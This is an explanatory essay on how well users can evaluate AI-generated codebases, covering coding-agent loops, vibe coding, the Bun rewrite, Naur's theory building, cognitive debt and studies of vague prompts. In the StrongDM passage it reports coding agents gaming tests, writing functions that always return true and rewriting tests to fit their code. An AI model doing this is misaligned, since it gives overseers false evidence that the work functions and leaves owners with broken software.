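# AI-generated codebases and their users' ability to evaluate them

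## How users come to have code they did not write

A codebase is all the source files, settings and tests that make up a piece of software. Tests are small programs that run parts of the software and check whether the results are what its makers want. An AI-generated codebase is one that an AI system wrote, wholly or mostly, from requests in ordinary language. People have always used software they could not read, but somebody had written it. A person can now own a codebase that nobody wrote by hand and perhaps nobody has read.

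On a software team, a programmer proposes changes to the codebase in a pull request. A colleague then reads the changes, asks questions and may request corrections, a process called code review. Once the colleague approves, the programmer merges the changes into the shared codebase. Review catches some mistakes and leaves at least two people knowing what the change does. Someone who works alone with an AI system has no such routine unless they set one up.

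Coding agents read files, edit them and run commands, repeating these steps until they mark a programming task as done. Each agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known agents.

### One request, from prompt to running software

Suppose the secretary of a tennis club, who has never programmed, asks an agent for a web app where members can book a court by the hour, get a confirmation email, and cancel if it rains. She also wants a page that lists all the bookings. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described how their agents handle a request in the tools they sell to developers. This example assumes that a product for non-programmers works in much the same way.

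*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex agent works. A program combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, then sends the whole text to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. If it requests a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times in one turn, until the model produces a message with no further tool request. No outside check has to succeed before the loop stops. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

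Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same loop into gathering context, acting and verifying. For the tennis club it might go like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What the secretary sees | What she does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Looks through the project folder and any standing instructions | A line or two of progress | Instructions that the product's maker added |
| Plan | Picks a programming language, a database and a way for members to log in | Perhaps a short plan | The options it passed over |
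| Edit | Writes a few dozen files | File names going by | Their contents, unless she opens them |
| Test | Starts the app, writes and runs tests, repairs what fails | A note that the tests pass | The cases that no test covers |
| Summarise | Writes a closing message | A paragraph and a link | Whatever the paragraph omits |

Bolin remarks that the main output of a coding agent is often the code on the user's machine, and that the closing message mostly signals that the turn is over. The secretary instead relies on the message and the link to the app. She opens the app, books a court, gets her email, cancels, and is satisfied. Checking the app by running it would reveal a broken booking button. But it would not reveal whether the server also gives every member's phone number to any stranger who requests the list, because the screens she sees would look the same.

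Agents can involve the user more than this. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In its automatic mode, the default in the most common set-ups of recent versions, a separate program screens most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the user gets fewer questions. The manual mode seems unlikely to help the secretary, who cannot tell a safe command from a dangerous one and would presumably get into the habit of approving every request.

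Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, so she can undo an edit, but Anthropic warns that this does not cover changes to databases or to anything already published. When a conversation grows longer than the model can take in, the tool replaces it with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early on. If her first message said that juniors may not book after eight, the agent could be working without that rule twenty requests later.

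### From finishing lines to writing codebases

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and practitioner sources, describes a shift in roughly three stages. Early tools completed a line or block that the programmer had begun. Later tools produced code from needs the programmer described in conversation. Agents then began to plan tasks, run commands and change several files with little human input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates this shift at one company. Staff began copying short snippets from chatbots in 2023, agents began to write and edit whole files in 2025, and agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

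With each stage, users had fewer occasions to look at the code. A programmer who accepts a suggested line sees it at the cursor, and one who pastes a snippet must at least find where it goes. An agent inserts the code itself, so reading it becomes a separate task that someone has to choose to do.

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X to describe accepting a model's code without reading it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, reprints the post. "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," Karpathy wrote. A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. He pasted error messages back to the model without comment, and when it could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He admitted that the code grew beyond his usual comprehension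 and that he would have to read through it for a while to understand it. He thought the method was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

Karpathy is an expert programmer and could have read the code, but many of the people who later adopted his method could not. The tools also changed quickly. Claude Code came out as a research preview in the same month as his post. *The big bang*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by DT Next, places the larger jump in November 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI released new versions of the models behind their agents and programmers found that an agent could write a whole program with very little guidance.

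Meanwhile the term spread to nearly any programming by prompt. *Vibe Coding* objects to this broad use and proposes "agentic programming" for the work of professionals who have a model write all the code but still review it and care about its structure. Siddeeq and colleagues give two definitions. The minimum one requires only that the developer states what is wanted mainly in natural language and that a model writes and revises the code. The stricter one, closer to Karpathy's usage, adds that line-by-line review is reduced or absent and that the developer accepts or rejects the result mainly by how it behaves. The stricter definition is more useful for asking what users can evaluate, because it specifies how they judge the result. The club secretary is vibe coding in this sense, but a software engineer who reads each diff before approving it is not, even if a model writes all his code.

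### How much code agents now write

The highest figures come from the companies that build the models. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, while its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experiments. Pichai (2026) says in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives 25% for October 2024.

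In January, Fortune (2026) reported much lower shares elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive had put the company's share at about 30% in April 2025, and a study in the journal *Science* found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions in its US sample from GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's software. If these shares have risen as fast as Google's, the figures are already out of date.

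Both Anthropic and Google sell coding tools, and Pichai does not explain how Google counts. More importantly, the share of lines written by AI does not measure how much of the code anyone has read. Pichai adds that engineers approve all of that 75%, but an engineer can approve code after reading it for an hour or glancing at it.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a project at the outer limit of what one person can now produce. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. He moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, chiefly to get rid of a recurring class of memory bugs. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the codebase well would have needed about a year to rewrite it. With up to 64 copies of Claude running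 at once, the rewrite took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The merged change added just over a million lines. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this is also a company's account of its own product.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and tried the method on three files before using it to port 1,448. Two other copies of Claude then reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. Bun's existing tests, which do not depend on the language Bun is written in, had to pass on every platform. Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days, changed their instructions when he saw a mistake recurring, checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" beside the original.

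To read all of the million new lines in 11 days, at ten hours a day, he would have had to read about two and a half lines every second. The port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and then stopped, which his team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of release builds, so the fault never appeared in the developers' debugging builds.

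### Two different gaps

Neither Sumner nor the club secretary has fully read the code they have. Sumner can judge any given page of his, but there are far too many pages for him to read. The secretary can't read code, though her app might run to only three thousand lines, which someone who can would get through in an afternoon.

Sumner's project produces more code than the available people have time to review, whereas the secretary doesn't know enough to judge the code. These problems need mostly different remedies. More reviewers or smaller changes would help Sumner, but even a free month would do very little for the secretary. Most discussion of "unreviewed AI code" doesn't distinguish between these problems, so people use evidence about one to settle arguments about the other.

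Users fall roughly into three groups by how much they know about programming. Non-programmers have no training. Novices have some training but little practice, and can often follow a line of code without noticing what is missing around it. Professionals have work experience writing or reviewing code. The groups overlap, since a professional who has an agent write in an unfamiliar language becomes partly a novice again, and anyone can run out of time to check the code.

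Neither gap can be assumed to be widening. Showing that the gap in time is widening would require measuring, in the same organisations over the same period, both how much code arrives and how many hours people have to examine it at a constant standard of care. Nearly all the published figures are about the amount of code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It cautions that line counts overstate the gain and says that human review has become a new bottleneck, but does not give the hours. DT Next describes a financial company that went from 25,000 to 250,000 lines a month and built up a million lines awaiting review. If its reviewers had just been keeping pace before, clearing that backlog at the old rate would take them 40 months. But the company is anonymous, and the figures come from the chief executive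 of a security firm with an interest in the problem. Counts of pull requests have also risen, but they have the same weakness as line counts.

Knowledge is harder to measure. Researchers would have to give users code that agents had written for them, with known faults in it, and ask what it does and what would happen if some part changed. They would then have to repeat the test a year or two later with comparable people and the kind of software users were requesting by then. The average score could fall because more non-programmers had started using agents, even if no one knew less than before. It could also fall because the same people had moved on from a page of fixture dates to an app that takes payments. The gap between users' code and their understanding of it might even narrow if agents became good at explaining what they had built.

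### Inherited code

Programmers will object that little of this is new. Much of their job has always been maintaining code that someone else wrote, often someone who left years ago, with little documentation and a few comments that are no longer true. Companies depend on such code, usually without failing because of it.

Unlike AI-generated code, inherited code once had a human author who understood it, at least well enough to write it. Some of that person's reasons can be recovered from notes, old review comments, or a phone call. DT Next reports that the code's creator used to be responsible for fixing problems, and that companies using agents are often unsure who is responsible now. Sachin Kamdar, co-founder of the agent company Elvex, told the paper that he requires a human to review all of his company's code because otherwise something will break and nobody will know why.

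Claude Code does, however, leave a fuller record than most departed colleagues, because it stores every message, command and result of each session on the user's machine. The user can also ask an agent to read the codebase and explain it. According to Anthropic's guide, an agent in a new session starts without the earlier conversation, apart from any notes it saved. Its explanation is therefore based largely on a fresh reading of the files, as a newly hired programmer's would be.

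Sumner's port is more like ordinary inherited code than its size suggests. He argues that anyone who understood the Zig code understands the Rust code, because the agents translated it piece by piece and kept its structure. The tennis club's code has no earlier version, so no one there started with that kind of understanding.

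## Three views on whether someone must understand the code

The tennis club's app works, and nobody understands it. Programmers and researchers disagree about whether that matters. Some think every program needs people who understand it, while others think thorough checks of what it does are enough. Many experienced programmers take a middle position, that a skilled person should decide which parts to read. The dispute is older than coding agents, and the best-known argument for the first view dates from 1985.

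### The case that someone must understand it

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory if they can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of it deals with, and why each piece is the way it is. They can also see what a requested change resembles in the existing program, and so where the change belongs.

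The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any program in use will need changes, because the world around it changes and because using it gives people new ideas.
2. Programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour. Some of these extend the program's design, while others are patches that gradually ruin it.
3. Only someone who has the theory can tell the two apart.
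4. Nobody can write the theory down in full, because it depends on recognising similarities for which nobody can state the criteria, as with faces or the taste of wine.
5. So the text and its documentation can't pass the theory on, and new programmers have to work alongside people who already have it.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and giving useful results, but its death becomes apparent when people ask for changes and nobody can make them intelligently. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a program's theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

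He drew on two cases. In the first, one group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the annotated code and long design notes, and could ask the first group for advice. It still proposed additions, in several major instances, that ignored features discussed at length in the documentation and would have wrecked the compiler's structure. The first group spotted the problem instantly each time and suggested something simpler. Other programmers later took over without that advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless. The second case was an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers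 at the customers' sites had full documentation but regularly got stuck on problems that the experienced programmers solved easily.

These are anecdotes, some of them second-hand, but they support the fifth premise fairly well. The fourth looks weaker than it did in 1985. Naur argued that no set of rules could capture the similarities, and inferred that only people could see them. That inference no longer holds, because software now recognises faces without anyone having stated the criteria. An agent might well recognise where a change belongs. But because it starts each session with only the files and whatever notes it saved, it would have to rebuild its understanding of the program each time, which Naur thought nobody could do from such materials. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents can.

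In Naur's terms, the tennis club's app was never alive, though the secretary has half of a theory of it. She knows why juniors may not book after eight, and Naur insisted that only someone who understands the surrounding world can decide what a program should deal with. But she can't connect that knowledge to the code.

Margaret-Anne Storey, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria, applies Naur's idea to AI-generated code in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (*ACM Queue*, May 2026). Programmers have long used "technical debt" for the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later, and Storey adds two other kinds. Cognitive debt is the shared understanding of a system that its team has lost or never built. Intent debt is the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people or agents could consult when making changes.

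Storey gives the example of a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

Storey asks for less than Naur does. She thinks no single person has to understand the whole system, as long as the team collectively understands enough to change it safely. She grants that programmers have always worked with partial understanding and that AI may reduce technical debt, but she worries about how fast understanding can now be lost. People who write code by hand, even badly, build at least a partial picture of it because they have to work out what it is meant to do, a step that people who accept generated code can skip. The loss is also hard to notice. In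 a February post, Storey (2026) remarks that cognitive debt rarely shows up as a failed build. Her article also cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that people who adopt AI output with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong.

Her remedies mostly involve people talking. Team members explain code they didn't write to one another, and review each other's changes partly to spread knowledge. They might also have an agent rebuild a feature in a different way, to learn from the comparison. She is wary of letting AI write the explanations, because the team would then have the documents without having done the thinking. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reprints on his blog, Armin Ronacher describes what teams used to get from working slowly. To change a colleague's storage code, he had to read it and ask questions. He thinks much of that slowness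 was waste, but some of it helped people come to share an understanding of the code.

Storey's evidence is thin. It comes mainly from one class and her conversations with practitioners. She doesn't say how much of the students' code AI had written, and a rushed student team could lose track of its project without any AI. Storey also wants teams to record their intent as they make decisions, but Naur's second group had plenty of records and still misunderstood the design. In a later post that compares recorded intent to road signs, Storey (2026) concedes that people sometimes get lost even when the signs are there and accurate. Both Storey and Naur could be right if records help people who already have part of the theory and do much less for people who have none, such as the secretary.

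### The case that checked behaviour is enough

Almost no Rust programmers read the machine instructions that the Rust compiler produces, and some people expect that programmers will stop reading source code too. Their slogan is "source code is the new assembly code", which refers to a readable notation for machine instructions that few programmers now work in. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, quotes the slogan and then lists reasons people still need to read source code.

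The argument is that owners want a program that does certain things, and the code is only a means to that. Reading code is an indirect way to find out what it does, and tired readers miss things, whereas a machine can run thousands of checks an hour. If the code is bad, an agent can replace it, so nobody needs to spend ten years patching it as Naur's programmers did. This is quite a good reply to Naur, who himself recommended rewriting dead programs, although he assumed the new team would build a theory of the program as they wrote it. Laurie Voss, whom Willison also quotes, expects the costs of reviewing, fixing and operating software to collapse as the cost of writing it has. People's remaining work would be to find out what others want and define it precisely.

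In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, Justin McCarthy (2026) describes his own experience of working this way. McCarthy is co-founder and chief technology officer of StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to other systems. In July 2025 he and two colleagues formed a team with the rules that humans must neither write nor review code. He calls the result a software factory. Others call it a "dark factory", after plants where robots work with the lights off. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) traces that label to Dan Shapiro's scale of AI-assisted programming.

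The team didn't get far until it added tests, and then the agents began to cheat. A function that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test, and an agent can also rewrite a test to suit its code. So the team wrote scenarios, which describe a user doing something from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase so that the agents couldn't see them in advance. A language model judges the results. The team defines "satisfaction" as the share of observed runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user. If agents ran 200 scenarios five times each and the model approved 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction would be 97%.

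The team built working imitations of the outside services its software relied on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. These let it run thousands of scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous on the live services.

Willison visited the team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), he says the team's software managed user permissions across connected services, and that security software was the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed code. He likens the scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, which is expensive but effective. He is wary of the cost, though, because McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Willison estimates that this comes to about $20,000 a month.

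McCarthy's post gives no satisfaction scores or count of faults found after release. It therefore shows that a small team can work without reading code, but not how good the resulting software is. Stanford Law School objects that the two rules reverse how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this.

### How far the comparison with compilers holds

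A compiler takes programs written in a language whose rules, with few exceptions, determine what each valid program must do. The compiler can choose among many sets of instructions, but all of them must do what the rules require. If the compiled program does something else, the compiler has a bug, and an expert can establish this without asking what the programmer intended. When the input breaks the rules, the compiler normally stops and reports an error.

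The secretary asked that members be able to book a court by the hour. She did not say whether one member may book three courts at once, what happens if two members press the button in the same second, or who can see who has booked. The agent has to settle all of this to write the app, and it may do so without asking her. Storey observes that agents accept underspecified prompts, fill in the gaps and produce plausible results. Several quite different apps would fit the secretary's request, so in many respects there is no correct translation for anyone to check. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) note in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* that earlier attempts to program in English often allowed only a restricted form of it to avoid this ambiguity.

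People often object that agents are unpredictable. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same prompt in the same context can produce different code. This seems to me a lesser problem than the agent making choices that the secretary never considered, which would happen even if it produced the identical app every time.

What people keep matters more. A Rust programmer keeps the source and can discard the machine instructions, because the compiler will produce them again. The secretary's prompts are scattered through a long conversation and leave most things out, so the generated code is the only complete record of how the app behaves. Anyone who wants to know its rule on double bookings has to look there, or have an agent look. StrongDM has tried using a specification in place of source code. Willison reports that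 the company released one of its tools as three text files that specify it in detail, with instructions to give them to a coding agent. Two people who do so will probably get programs that differ wherever the files leave behavior unspecified.

Compilers have also earned trust through shared use. Thousands of programmers rely on the same compiler, and when a fault harms one of them, it gets reported and fixed for everyone. The tennis club's codebase has only the club's members to find its faults.

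The comparison works best when the input is a program. Sumner could compare his port with the old Zig code, using a test suite that Willison says makes a million assertions, but 19 regressions still got through. Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* defends factories without human reviewers, provided their owners correctly define what they want and how they will prove they got it. The company replaces old systems, so it usually has a running program to consult on both points, whereas the secretary has only her own idea of what she wants.

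Supporters of the second view could drop the comparison and keep most of their case, which depends on the checks. They would still need someone to decide what to check.

### The case for reading selectively

In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison uses the term to mean developing software with the help of coding agents. The engineer chooses what to build, specifies it in enough detail, gives the agents suitable tools, and verifies and corrects the results until confident in them. Willison doesn't think verification always requires reading all the code. In a note from August, he wrote that looking over every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change".

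On this view, experts should read the code where a mistake would do serious harm and rely on tests, documentation and use for the rest, because their time is limited and they know which mistakes are serious. An O'Reilly article describes such a division of labour on the team that makes Claude Code. AI handles style, obvious bugs and a first round of tests. Domain experts handle security-sensitive code, anything touching legal risk, and trust boundaries, the places where a program takes in data or requests from outsiders. The work is divided by how much harm a mistake could do, not by the size of the change, so a three-line change to who can log in would go to an expert.

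In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reviews every line agents write, even for software that other people depend on. He says he knows Claude Code will get routine tasks right, such as creating a web address that runs a database query and returns the results. He compares this with using another team's image-resizing service, whose code he would read only if something went wrong.

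He then argues against himself. Unlike a human team, Claude Code has no reputation and can't answer for its work. Every time unread code turns out fine, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment, which he calls the normalization of deviance. He also can't judge a project by its appearance any more, since he can produce a hundred saved changes, good documentation and thorough tests in half an hour. He would rather know that someone has used the software daily for two weeks. A slide from a talk by Storey quotes him as saying that, after prompting whole features into existence without reviewing them, he found himself "getting lost in my own projects".

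Willison still reads code closely when the stakes are high. In September he and Alex Garcia used three AI models to audit Datasette, their data-publishing software, then spent almost a week on the security fixes. For most of the problems, one person wrote a test that exposed the fault and the other fixed it, so both had looked at each one.

Selective reading is easier when changes are small, but agents tend to make large ones, so the engineer has to insist on small pieces. The post on John D. Cook's blog reports that agents commonly write two or three times as much code as necessary. In one session, an agent took half an hour to write a few hundred lines, and its user then spent four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them. Wang, Yang and colleagues likewise found in *Position* that agents' successful changes on a standard set of programming tasks were consistently longer than the reference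 solutions.

Others want to move the reading from the code to a specification. In spec-driven development, as Díaz and colleagues describe it, a team keeps a written specification under version control, so that every change to it is on record, and agents derive the code, tests and documentation from it. The specification acts as a contract. Reviewers compare the evidence with what it requires instead of guessing what someone wanted, and newcomers read it before they read any code. For the tennis club it might include these lines:

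- Only the secretary may see members' phone numbers.
- A member may hold at most two future bookings.
- Juniors may not book after eight.

Each line gives someone something to check and gives an agent a rule that remains available after the original conversation is gone. Storey proposes much the same remedy for intent debt. But a specification can't include a rule that nobody thought of, and Naur would doubt that newcomers could learn the program from it. Díaz and colleagues draw mainly on practitioners' reports, talks and vision papers, and present their account as a first step, not a validated theory.

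All of this helps people who lack the time to read the code, but it does little for people who lack the knowledge, because choosing what to read takes the same expertise as reading it. Willison says he still relies on 25 years of experience and that agents amplify what people already know. He is happy for anyone to vibe code a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, but calls it "grossly irresponsible" to build software for other people that way. The tennis club's app doesn't meet his standard for vibe coding because it holds other people's phone numbers.

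### Easier to check than to make

Some results take far more skill to make than to judge. Thorgeirsson and colleagues call this the verification-generation asymmetry. Their example is apps with a graphical interface, whose design and behaviour users can often evaluate by looking and clicking. The secretary can see at once that a button on the booking page is in the wrong place, even though she could not have written the page herself.

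An access rule is different because it covers everything that must not happen. Suppose the app has four kinds of visitor (the secretary, adult members, juniors and strangers), 15 kinds of page or record, and four things a visitor might do with each (view, add, change or delete). That makes 240 combinations, and the secretary might try a dozen of them in a normal week. One wrong combination breaks the rule, and she can't learn anything from her successful bookings about the combinations she hasn't tried.

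| What the club wants | What would settle it | What ordinary use reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A clear page layout | Looking at it on a phone and a computer | Nearly everything |
| A confirmation email | Making a booking and reading the email | Most faults, for that kind of booking |
| No double bookings | Many attempts to book one slot at the same instant | Nothing, until two members collide |
| Private phone numbers | Every kind of visitor trying every route to the data | Nothing, perhaps even after a leak |

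Reading the code can help with the last two, depending on how the agent arranged it. If every request passes through one check, an expert can read that check and be fairly confident. If each page has its own check, the expert has to find any page that lacks one. A system like StrongDM's could also run all 240 combinations in minutes. But someone must first tell it that phone numbers are private, and the secretary never did because it seemed too obvious to mention.

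### Where the views part

The three views differ partly over how much risk is acceptable, which no study can settle. They also rest on different answers to six questions of fact:

1. Do users say what they want precisely enough for anyone to check the result against it?
2. Do people who direct an agent come to understand the code well enough to predict what a change to it would do?
3. Can users tell when generated code is wrong, including when the fault doesn't show on the screen?
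4. Do human reviewers have enough hours to examine the code that matters as agents produce more of it?
5. Can tests and AI reviewers catch the faults that a competent human reader would catch, even when AI also wrote the code?
6. Does code that its owners don't understand cost more to change later, even when an agent makes the changes?

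## Do users ask for codebases precisely enough to check the result?

Checking software means comparing what it does with what its owner wants it to do. Suppose a tennis club secretary asks an AI for a booking app and says that juniors must not book after eight, but does not mention members' phone numbers. A tester who had only her messages could check the booking rule, but could not call it a fault if the app showed the phone numbers to everybody.

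### What people leave out of their prompts

Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation*, watched eight graduate students and eight professional developers ask AI tools for code while thinking aloud. Half used GitHub Copilot and half used GPT-Engineer, an early tool for generating whole codebases from a description. Each person did three tasks, which included creating small programs, such as a calculator or a stopwatch, and changing existing code. The researchers looked only at the first prompt for each task, 48 in all.

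Participants stated functional requirements, meaning things the program should do, in 47 of the prompts. They described the problem behind the request in 27, the look of the screen in 23 and constraints on the program in 15. Only nine prompts covered what should happen when something goes wrong, and only three gave an example that could serve as a test. For example, someone might ask for a calculator without saying what it should show when a user divides by zero.

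The researchers also compared each prompt with what the participant had said aloud before writing it. In 20 of the 48 tasks, the prompt left out at least one requirement the participant had mentioned, and 13 of the 16 participants did this at least once. All of them could program, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. One participant realised only when judging the result that the prompt should have said the program must keep checking for input.

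Participants rated the code 2.8 out of 5 on average. They complained of missing or wrong functions in 13 tasks, code that would not run in nine, incomplete code in seven and hard-to-maintain code in six. Fewer mentioned incorrect or unreadable code, or not knowing where the new code should go. In five tasks they blamed their own vague prompt.

Eibl and colleagues group the problems into six challenges. GPT-Engineer ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, and participants had to put Copilot's code in place themselves. Much of what went wrong therefore reflects the tools of the time. The last column of this table is an interpretation of the causes, not a finding of the study.

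| Challenge | How often it arose | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or blank code | 19 tasks | The old model |
| Inadequate communication | 31 incomplete prompts; seven people found the code hard to follow | Users, and code with few comments |
| Ignored context | 12 of 24 editing tasks | The old tools |
| Missing instructions for use | 10 instances | The old tools |
| Partly correct or unusable code | 17 cases | The old model, perhaps made worse by incomplete prompts |
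| Ignored requirements | 3 instances | The old model |

Current agents run their code and fix what fails, so they would probably notice a missing file. But running the code can't reveal a requirement that the user didn't state.

In interviews, participants said they did not adopt such tools because the tools were too limited, took too much effort to prompt and correct, and were hard to control. Some said the tools saved no time, and a few worried about privacy and the legal status of the code. Better models may have weakened most of these objections, but probably not the concerns about privacy and legal status.

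The researchers then surveyed 21 tools, comparing features including how each one finds relevant code, checks its own work, explains its results and handles ambiguous requests. Many avoided asking the user questions. Browser-based tools aimed at people who can't program tended to explain the least. They typically showed only the finished product, and some kept their plans hidden.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) samples *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logs from people's real sessions with coding agents, and finds that 56% of the sampled sessions began with instructions that left out something the task turned out to need. An agent could have anticipated many of the missing requirements from the project itself. The logs don't record what users had in mind but didn't type, so they can't show whether a user forgot a requirement or discovered it halfway through.

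Incomplete instructions don't seem to ruin most sessions. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* at 50 or above for success, while the 50 lowest-rated sessions scored between 2 and 15. But failing to meet a requirement that nobody mentioned would be unlikely to lower the score. The users in such logs may also be better at giving instructions than the secretary. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey, finds that professionals supply richer context and that non-developers more often leave the code entirely to the AI.

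### Who describes software well

Thorgeirsson and colleagues tested whether some people are better than others at getting working software out of a prompt. They gave 100 university students in Zurich three tasks on a platform where Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and the students couldn't see it. The students had to reproduce one working app, add features to another, and reproduce a toy app with labels chosen to give no clue to its purpose. The first two apps had everyday uses, scheduling courses and exams and planning meals.

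The students also took a computer science test and wrote a short essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert. Success at vibe coding had a correlation of 0.39 with scores on the test and 0.29 with scores on the essay, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Together, the two scores accounted for about 21% of the variation in success.

General reasoning ability explains part of this. Controlling for it reduced the correlation for computer science to 0.28 and the one for writing to 0.19, which was no longer statistically significant. Prompt quality, as graded by an expert, had a correlation of 0.48 with success and could statistically account for about half the link between essay writing and results. Among the students, more frequent users of language models did slightly worse, which is some evidence against the idea that people will learn to prompt simply through practice.

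None of this proves that a course in programming or writing would help. It is a bit surprising that computer science mattered when nobody could see the code. The researchers suggest that studying the subject may train people to break a problem into parts, or give them a more exact vocabulary.

The students had an easier job than the secretary in one respect, because they had a finished app to try out and describe, while she has to decide what should happen when two members want the same court. In all but three of 300 submissions, they had used every relevant feature of the app before handing in their own version. Even so, their average score was only 0.45 out of 1, partly because some ran out of time. They had all completed an introductory computer science course, so the study doesn't show how non-programmers would do.

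### A teacher's app for school trips

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how Cristina Mancas, who teaches at a primary school in Bucharest, used AI Studio to build an app for managing school trips. She had never developed software, but she was skilled at using apps built in Microsoft Access, a database program, and had completed an online course on Google's AI tools. Her co-author, Christian Mancas, is a database specialist who had previously built the apps she needed.

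Her request, written in Romanian, was far more detailed than the secretary's. She specified that a class has between 10 and 27 students, that each student belongs to at most one class a year, and that only members of a class may join its trips. She also wrote that the school needs a list of students who have not paid by the day before a trip. Christian Mancas added four technical requirements about the database. AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes. According to its closing summary, the app met every requirement.

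The two then spent more than 24 hours testing it. He checked the database's design, its queries and the backup file, while she tested how the app behaved.

| What the request specified | What testing found |
|---|---|
| Students born after 2013 and at least six when they enrol | The calendar control blocked early birth dates, but the app accepted any date typed by hand, even one in the future |
| A list of students who had not paid | The on-screen list included everyone registered for a trip |
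| Totals for each trip | The headings were one column out of line with the figures |
| A Microsoft Access application | A web app that imitated Access |
| Nothing about when a class's trips may take place | The app accepted a trip in the year 1 |
| Nothing about duplicate trips (left out on purpose) | The app accepted the same trip twice |

She could find the fault with birth dates because she had a rule to test and tried more than one way of breaking it. The testers also saw that a student's age stayed the same after they changed the birth date. The trip in the year 1 broke no written rule, but anyone who organises school trips would know it was wrong.

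Even a rule that looks exact can change between the request and the tests. In the English translation of the request, students must be born "after 2013", and the app's summary put the cut-off at the end of that year. In the paper's discussion of the tests, the rule is that nobody may be born before 2013. A child born in June 2013 would meet this later rule but not the original.

Someone who always used the calendar control would have concluded that the limit on birth dates worked. Mancas and Mancas say in their conclusion that the code enforces all the requested rules, but then list the typed dates among its worst features.

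The request also doesn't specify who may open the app, which is meant to hold children's names and birth dates. The app was published online with invented data so that several people could test it at once. The paper reports no test of whether a stranger could read or change the records.

Few non-programmers have a database specialist to help them or 24 hours to spare for testing. The testing took roughly 200 times as long as the building. Christian Mancas wrote a real Access version from the same request in about four hours. The precise request provided many more things to check, so part of the teacher's difficulty became a lack of time rather than a lack of knowledge.

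### Clinicians and small tools

Some non-programmers avoid much of this by asking for simpler programs. Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe coding for clinicians*, describe a calculator for eye clinics that takes the dates of two injections and gives the interval in weeks and days. It took less than 15 minutes to make. The whole requirement fits in a sentence, and a user can check the result for any pair of dates against a calendar. The makers checked the code as well as the results.

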